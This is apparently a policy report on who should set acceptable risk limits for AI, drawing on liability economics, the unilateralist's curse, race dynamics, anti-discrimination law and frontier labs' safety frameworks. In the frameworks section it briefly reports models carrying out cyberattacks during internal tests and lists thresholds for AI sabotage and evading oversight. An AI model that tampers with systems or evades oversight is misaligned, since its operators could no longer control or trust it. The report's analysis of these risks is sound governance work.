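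The Tuskegee study offers some of the best evidence of such an effect. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, deceived them about their condition, and withheld treatment even after penicillin had become standard. Newspapers exposed the study in July 1972. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the disclosure, at different distances from the site of the study. If the disclosure caused mistrust, its effect should be strongest among the men who most resembled the victims and lived nearest to them.

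Alsan and Wanamaker found that these men visited doctors and hospitals less after 1972 and that more of them died. They estimated that the disclosure reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

Other research casts doubt on the idea that Tuskegee alone explains today's mistrust. Dwayne Brandon, Lydia Isaac and Thomas LaVeist surveyed Baltimore residents and reported in 2005 that Black respondents trusted medical care less than white ones did, but that knowing about Tuskegee did not predict mistrust. They suggested that people's wider experience of discrimination mattered more. Their survey measured opinions three decades after the disclosure, so it does not directly contradict a fall in hospital visits in the 1970s. The figure of 1.5 years also depends on the assumption that, without the disclosure, the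 health of older Black men near Tuskegee would have followed the same trend as the comparison groups'.

In a more recent case, the Dutch tax authority spent years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often demanding that they repay all the benefits they had received over a small mistake. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications officials should check. The model rated applicants without Dutch citizenship as higher risk, and officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data.

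The harsh repayment rules applied to everyone, but the model made some families much more likely to face them. A developer that measured only the model's accuracy would have missed most of the harm, which depended on what officials did after the model flagged a family.

A developer abroad is unlikely to know which errors will remind people of an earlier injustice, so this history supports Raman and colleagues' claim that industry should not set the tolerance alone. It offers less support for leaving the decision to governments, because public bodies committed both wrongs. People from the affected groups would also need a say.

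The limit also should not depend entirely on a group's grievances. A group that has been harmed but has not complained, or that has only recently arrived in a country, may show little mistrust, yet its members need accurate diagnoses as much as anyone else. A group's history is therefore a better reason to tighten its limit than to loosen it.

### Legal limits and how they change

American employment law has a numerical rule for unequal outcomes. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring test shows signs of "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of the applicants from group A and 38% of those from group B, the ratio is 0.76, and the employer may have to show that the test is relevant to the job. Dan Biddle writes in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) that a Californian committee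 chose the fraction in the early 1970s as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%.

The four-fifths rule would give odd results for AI errors. In the diagnostic example, the system is right for 89% of group B and 99% of group A, a ratio of 0.90, which would pass. But its error rate is eleven times as high for group B, at 11% versus 1%. A regulator that borrowed the rule would have to decide whether to compare accuracy or error rates.

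The rule belongs to a broader doctrine called disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine. The stated reason was that it pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But a company that sells hiring software now faces less risk of a federal investigation for the same unequal results, so the official tolerance changed in practice within a day, without any new evidence about the harm.

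American regulators have also acted against unequal errors under other laws. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers because of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

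European Union law also prohibits indirect discrimination, but it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court can therefore accept a larger gap in a system that saves lives than in one that only saves money, but developers cannot know in advance how large a gap is legal. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

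British public bodies must have "due regard" to equality when they act. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never properly checking whether its live face recognition software was biased. The court did not need to find actual bias. In a later case against the Metropolitan Police, a court dismissed claims that live face recognition was racially biased and used arbitrarily, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.

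Neither ruling set a maximum gap between groups. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could decide how many false matches are acceptable and for whom. The police chiefs made and reversed that decision in 2024 without telling the public.

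## Why a developer's own limit departs from the public's

When British police chiefs went back to a looser face recognition threshold, they gained leads, while innocent people in the database bore the false matches. A company that decides how much risk its model may carry is in a similar position. Developers have several reasons to choose a different limit from the one the people at risk would choose, and some of these reasons apply even to a developer with the best intentions. If developers were likely to choose as those people would, countries and sectors could leave the choice to developers despite wide differences in risk tolerance.

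### Harm that a firm would never pay for

A firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared the cost that society would want a firm to minimise with the cost that the firm minimises when only the threat of a lawsuit restrains it:

Society's cost = x + p(x) × h

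Firm's cost = x + p(x) × s × min(h, A)

Here x is what the firm spends on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises. An accident would do harm h, the victims would sue with probability s, and the firm has assets A. If sued, the firm pays the smaller of h and A. If the victims are certain to sue and the firm can pay in full, the two costs are the same and the firm takes as much care as society wants; otherwise it takes too little.

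Suppose a $200 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society would avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. A firm that can lose at most $20 billion would avoid an expected loss of only $100 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. If the victims were only 50% likely to sue, the safeguard would be worth $50 million to the firm. Shavell notes that victims may not sue when a harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn which AI model helped the attacker.

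On the same figures, the firm would accept a chance of disaster five times as high as society should. If $200 million could remove the risk, society should pay whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.2%, but the firm would pay only above 1%. For a $1 trillion disaster, the firm's limit would be 50 times looser than society's. For a harm of less than $20 billion, the two limits would be the same, provided the victims were certain to sue. A developer left to itself may therefore set sensible limits for everyday faults but far too loose ones for catastrophes.

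Courts also rarely ask whether a firm should have taken a risk at all. Under the negligence rule, the most common basis for accident claims, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a firm that takes enough care has no reason to carry out the risky activity less often, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. A developer could therefore test each model properly and still release too many models.

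### Reputation, insurance and liability reform

A developer can lose customers over a risky product even if nobody sues. Shavell points out that if customers knew a product's exact risk, they would pay less for a riskier one, and the seller would have the right incentive to reduce risk without any liability.

Competition can make firms more careful about everyday errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such errors cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. An agency that prevents them lowers its costs and wins business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full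 value of its safety work. The model does not include catastrophes.

Customers are much less likely to punish a developer for harm to strangers than for harm to themselves. A model that helps a terrorist build a weapon may still work well for everyone else who pays for it. After an attack, the public would probably turn against both the developer and its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. If a disaster cost each of ten developers $10 billion in lost sales, the one that caused it would bear only a tenth of the industry's loss.

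An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. But insurance also lets a developer pass on its losses, which can make it less careful. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance could still reduce harm on balance, particularly from catastrophes. Trout does not expect this to happen by default, and proposes a law that would lead the major developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly.

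The available cover may be too small, however. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. If the firm in the example bought that much cover on top of its $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth $102.5 million to the firm and its insurer together, still about half its price. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers also cannot price the risk until governments have settled who would be liable.

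Courts could instead raise the damages. If victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the right incentive for a harm of $5 billion. Doubling doesn't help for a harm of $100 billion, because the firm already cannot pay the original damages. Some reformers would make developers pay for near misses, while they still have the money. Suppose near misses were 40 times as common as disasters, and each near miss cost the developer $2 billion in damages. If the safeguard halved the chance of a near miss from 40% to 20%, it would save the developer $400 million on top of the original $100 million, and the total would match the full benefit to society. Thomas objects that legislators or courts would first have to define a near miss, and that they move too slowly for AI.

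Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know their models best, which favours relying on lawsuits, but they could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe, which favours regulation. In Shavell's 1983 model, the best policy often uses both. The regulator sets a minimum standard without knowing how dangerous each firm is, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum.

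### Founders and staff who care about safety

A developer might also buy the safeguard because its founders and staff care about the victims. If they counted the whole $100 billion loss as their own, they would make the same choice as society. They may also fear for themselves, since the worst disasters that people think advanced AI could cause would kill the developers too.

People who share a risk may still set a limit the public would reject. Solo rock climbers are fully exposed to the danger they create, yet they accept far more of it than HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours. A founder can also hope for wealth and fame if the technology succeeds, while most people exposed to the risk cannot.

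*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%, yet have continued to develop the technology. They may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk, or think that other companies would build it anyway. Either way, their own stake in avoiding a catastrophe has not led them to stop. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is still about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's upper limit for the public.

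Founders may also underestimate the risk. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups funded by venture capital. If a founder thinks a disaster is ten times less likely than it is, they would undervalue a safeguard by the same factor, even if they want to protect the public.

### The most tolerant developer sets the risk for everyone

Good intentions are not enough to prevent harm when any one of several developers can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

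Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of n developers has a probability q of mistakenly concluding the opposite. The probability that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 40%. With 20 developers it is 64%. To bring the group's chance of error down to 5%, each of the ten would have to reduce its own to about 0.5%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every developer cares only about the common good and their estimates are right on average, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

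The formula assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. In practice they read the same research and use similar tests, so they will often be wrong together. If the ten formed three groups whose members always agreed, the chance of a mistaken release would be 14%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 5%, the same as for a single developer.

Even when every developer estimates a risk correctly, the most tolerant one decides whether the public is exposed to it. Suppose ten developers agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Nine of them accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and the tenth accepts 1 in 100. The tenth releases the model, so the public faces a risk that the other nine rejected. This variation in risk tolerance is a reason not to let each institution set its own limit.

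*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that prominent researchers disagree dramatically about existential risk from AI, and that those least familiar with AI safety are also the least worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than the estimates of the three company heads. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous are less likely to start a company that develops it, so those in a position to build it may be more optimistic than other experts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such self-selection could distort even a vote among everyone able to act.

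Such a vote would still help. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring release, requiring at least six to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 40%, when any one could act alone, to about 3 in a million. Developers could also share their evidence, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, just as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than an item seems worth. All of these remedies require developers to give up some freedom to decide for themselves.

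In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

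A second objection is that people who act alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main criticism. The objection is reasonable for scientific ideas and most new products, which others can reject if they turn out badly. It is weaker for a model that could cause a disaster, because many successful releases would not make up for one that killed millions of people.

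The curse can also block beneficial models. If ten regulators could each block such a model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there would again be a 40% chance that at least one did. If each country sets its own limit, the most permissive country may decide for the others. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no single country can control what developers build at the frontier, since a company that finds one country's rules intolerable could move elsewhere. A national regulator solves the problem only for the developers it can reach, so the curse is an argument for a shared limit.

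### When rivals will not wait

Competition can lead developers to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Suppose developers A and B could each spend three more months testing a new model. If only one of them does, it loses $1 billion of business to the other. Each release without the extra testing adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $20 billion. The table shows A's expected gain or loss, compared with what it would earn if both did the extra testing.

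| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 0 | −$1.2 billion |
| A does not test | +$0.8 billion | −$0.4 billion |

Whatever B does, A is $800 million better off if it skips the tests. The same is true for B, so both skip them and each expects to lose $400 million, although both would have preferred that both test. The public, which had no part in the decision, faces an extra 2% chance of disaster.

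If A cared about every victim, and the disaster would cost the public $100 billion, A would test even if B did not. But A would then lose business with every release. Thomas argues that it could also lose the investors who pay for the computing power its next model needs. A well-meaning developer may decide that testing less is better than letting a more careless company take the lead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning a safety guarantee, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed the race would happen without him.

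This reasoning can be sound for each developer and still leave nobody responsible for the total risk. Suppose a model adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster, and a rival will release an equally dangerous one a month later. The first developer might count only the risk from the extra month, which is 0.1 percentage points. If the rival argues that its own model adds nothing because the first is already available, neither developer has counted the remaining 1.1 points. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers who include their competitors' expected models in the baseline could each behave recklessly, partly because they expect the others to. Raman and colleagues are particularly concerned about models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high.

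In the example, both developers would gain from a binding agreement to test for the same length of time, which may help explain why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation. But Thomas notes that competition law can block private agreements between rivals, and each developer would still be tempted to cheat. Koonin adds that rules for Western companies might let others overtake them. How serious this is depends on how close the competitors are. If the nearest unregulated rival were two years behind, three months of testing would shorten a developer's lead only slightly.

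### Deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result

A developer that measures a risk before deciding how much it will accept has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable. By then it may have spent heavily on the model and promised it to customers. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the limit in advance.

But a fixed limit gives the developer a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, and analysts give attackers a 50% chance of completing each step if they have completed the previous ones. The overall chance of success is then about 3%. If the analysts instead estimate 40% for each step, the overall chance falls by two-thirds, to about 1%. The change to each step is modest, and it would be hard to prove that 40% was wrong.

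Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each step. Assessors who never see the total estimate would find it hard to steer it below the limit. A developer that cared about safety would have good reason to adopt this method voluntarily, because even honest people can persuade themselves that a model they have spent a year building is safe. But as long as the developer chooses the assessors and can change the limit, outsiders have little assurance that it will accept an unwelcome result.

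### Risks imposed on people who did not choose them

Hadfield and Freedman argue that when a company decides which risks to accept, it chooses values for everyone else, and that only a government accountable to its citizens can make that choice legitimately. This problem, which they call a democratic deficit, would remain even if the developer were perfectly informed and unselfish.

Customers choose a developer when they buy its products, which may justify some of the risk to them, but a person who dies in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one. A better argument for letting developers set their own limits is that nobody asks for each stranger's consent to ordinary risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day and could not get permission from all of them. But the public accepts that risk partly because elected governments, rather than drivers, set the speed limits and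 can change them.

A developer could also consult the public before setting its limit, and might learn more about people's values than a distant legislature would. But the people it consulted could not overrule it or vote it out. Many people in the United States want the government to be more involved. Thomas reports that 80% of adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress is slower, and Hadfield and Freedman cite a survey in which nearly 70% said it was not doing enough to regulate AI.

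Neither survey gives the American government authority over people in other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic caused with the help of an American model killed people in proportion to population, about 24 out of 25 victims would be people living abroad.

A national government may have the same incentive problem as a company. Suppose a quarter of the $100 billion loss fell on the United States, roughly its share of the world economy. An American regulator that counted only American losses would value the $200 million safeguard at $125 million, and would not require it either. A government may give weight to foreign losses because it cares about allies and trade. But Koonin expects countries to abandon agreements on AI when keeping them becomes a burden, because leading in AI also brings military power.

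## Who sets the limits for AI today

Developers still set most of the limits on frontier AI. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have since built on those frameworks instead of setting their own limits. The US government has stopped individual models but has not published the level of risk it would accept.

### Three company frameworks

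Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches or approaches one. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
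| Abilities that trigger safeguards | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by the AI itself; automating research | Helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; manipulating people; speeding up AI research; evading oversight | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Severity of harm | For novel weapons, an event at least as bad as Covid-19 | "Significant" or "severe" harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
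| Accepted likelihood | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, although it has reported that attackers used its models. Only Google has one for manipulation. The companies also differ on how bad a disaster has to be to count as severe. An accident that killed 900 people and did $50 billion of damage would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm but would far exceed the figures in California's law.

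None of the three gives a likelihood, so nobody can work out how much risk the company accepts. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Two readers could sincerely say they were following this recommendation while accepting very different risks. If an attack would kill 10 million people, a reader who considers an increase significant at 1 in 1,000 a year would accept up to 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one who sets the threshold at 1 in 100,000 would accept up to 100.

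Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that remains, but in words rather than numbers. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low". The rating covers smaller harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. One reason for the change was that three models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Outsiders can tell that the risk went up, but not by how much.

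Google's framework also contains value judgments that look like technical ones. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends a middling level of security against theft. It reasons that society can adapt and automate its defences, so stronger security would probably not justify slowing innovation. That may be right, but Google bears much of the burden of stronger security, while a stolen model would mostly harm other people. A hospital with outdated software might weigh security against innovation differently.

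OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, and in November OpenAI announced additions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now prepares safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

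These frameworks do affect what companies do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in its forthcoming model Astra. A model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the thresholds in Google's framework and includes tests by outsiders. But in both cases the company itself decided what the tests meant and how cautious to be.

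### How Anthropic met its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had crossed one of its most important thresholds, for AI that automates research. Under its policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

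Anthropic announced the decision in a filing for investors on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

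Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for a benchmark, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report but says it was not free to discuss some of the material, including forecasts for future models.

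METR's review also shows how close the decision was over the summer. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, only 1.5% short of the threshold, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. Available measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to settle a difference of 1.5%, so the decision required judgment, which the policy leaves to Anthropic.

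Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold in July, clarifying that it is not met if AI tools merely keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed. The company said the threshold should detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which had proved hard to define. The distinction is sensible, but the company made it while the measurements were approaching the threshold.

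The February rewrite of the policy raises the same difficulty. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out an earlier version of the research threshold with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version contained a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The new one contains no such unconditional promise. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and the timing does not prove otherwise. But an outsider cannot tell whether a company changed its limit because it learned something or because the old limit was inconvenient.

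Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and searching them for signs of misconduct by staff or models, pursuing ambitious security research, and submitting its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer may disagree publicly but cannot overrule the company. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

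### When a rival is less careful

All three frameworks allow the company to take account of what its competitors do.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

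Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may lower its security recommendations for the same reason. This is hard to reconcile with its misuse thresholds, which measure risk against a world without generative AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% in that world, 3% with rivals' models available, and 3.1% once Google releases its own. The risk after Google's release is 2.1 percentage points higher than in a world without generative AI, but only 0.1 points higher than with rivals' models alone. Google could therefore conclude that its model is dangerous by the first measure and still find its release acceptable by the second.

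Anthropic's policy addresses the problem more explicitly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by arguing that it contributes only a small share of a high total risk from the industry's models, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The trust's members hold no shares in the company and can appoint directors.

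Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they can raise the total risk and keep it high. In a hypothetical example, three developers, A, B and C, have equally capable models. Attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, and always choose the one with the weakest safeguards. The table shows the share of attempts that each company's safeguards would let through.

| | A | B | C | Successful attempts per year |
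|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are careful | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| C weakens its safeguards | 1% | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| A and B relax theirs | 9% | 9% | 10% | 100 |
| C becomes careful again | 9% | 9% | 1% | 90 |

When A relaxes its safeguards, it adds no successful attacks, because the attackers are already using C's model. A would meet all of OpenAI's conditions, since it can confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and show that it remains more protective than C. B can do the same. But when C returns to its old standard, the attackers move to A and B, and the total falls only from 100 to 90. If A alone now tightened its safeguards, nothing would improve, because B's model would still be available. Each company's marginal risk is zero even though the total is nine times what it was at the start.

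A defender of these clauses would point out that, at the second step, A's strict safeguards may be turning away vaccine researchers without preventing a single attack. This is a good argument for letting A relax its safeguards, but not for letting it keep them relaxed once its rival tightens. A rule could avoid the trap by requiring companies to tighten again when the rival does, or by measuring every model against the same fixed baseline. The example also exaggerates how easily attackers find the weakest model. If some of them try whichever model they know best, A does add risk when it relaxes, and a careful assessment should detect it.

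Anthropic has added two commitments that call for more caution. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies when a close rival lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to weaken safeguards is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

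### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared all twelve published frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

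Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

Setting a risk tolerance was one of the companies' weakest areas, and all twelve scored below 25%. To score well, a company had to define the most risk it would accept in each risk area, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, ideally with a probability. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues add that when a tolerance is only implied, outsiders cannot easily notice if it loosens.

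Under the criteria, companies also get credit for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators when they set their tolerance. Raman and colleagues want something close to this, but current frameworks offer little of it. Anthropic's procedure provides for comments from staff, trusted experts and outside reviewers, who assess its reasoning and evidence. It has no step for asking the public how much risk they would accept. Google says it may involve governments and other outsiders where appropriate.

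In one case from the study, the draft framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The study does not establish why xAI removed them, but a limit does not protect anyone if the company drops it after a model exceeds it.

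The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly, and a company could score well while breaking its promises. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which has since been rewritten. The current version requires more reporting and outside review, which would probably raise some scores, but it still does not state what likelihood of harm the company accepts.

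A separate analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaches a similar verdict on the latest version of Google's framework. It credits Google with recommending better security and adding a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe. But it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

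Some developers have no framework. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, had not published one by the time of the study. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### European and Californian law

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws give the frameworks some legal force, but they largely keep the limits that companies set for themselves.

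The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not fix how much risk may remain. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the provider to specify in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to justify its choice. The provider must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable by those criteria.

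Like Norway's petroleum rules, this leaves the criteria to the company. Committing in advance makes it harder for a company to approve whatever result it gets, but does not require the company to choose a limit that the public would accept. Two providers could justify very different limits for the same danger and both comply.

The European Commission can still challenge a weak justification. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission rejected a provider's criteria, other developers would learn roughly where the Commission's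 own limit lies.

Article 9(5) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify an acceptable level of risk, and for many systems the provider makes the first judgment. The requirement is due to apply from the same dates as the duty to report serious incidents, starting in December 2027. A hospital buying a triage system before then has to rely on other laws, such as those on medical devices.

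California's law also relies on a document that the developer writes. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as one. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

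Penalizing companies for breaking their own rules can encourage them to write vague ones. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 than a promise to keep the risk "acceptable." If lawmakers want precise limits, they have to require precision as well as compliance. Laws that California passed in 2026 on independent assessment address a different weakness, the lack of outsiders to check developers' claims.

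### Washington and Beijing

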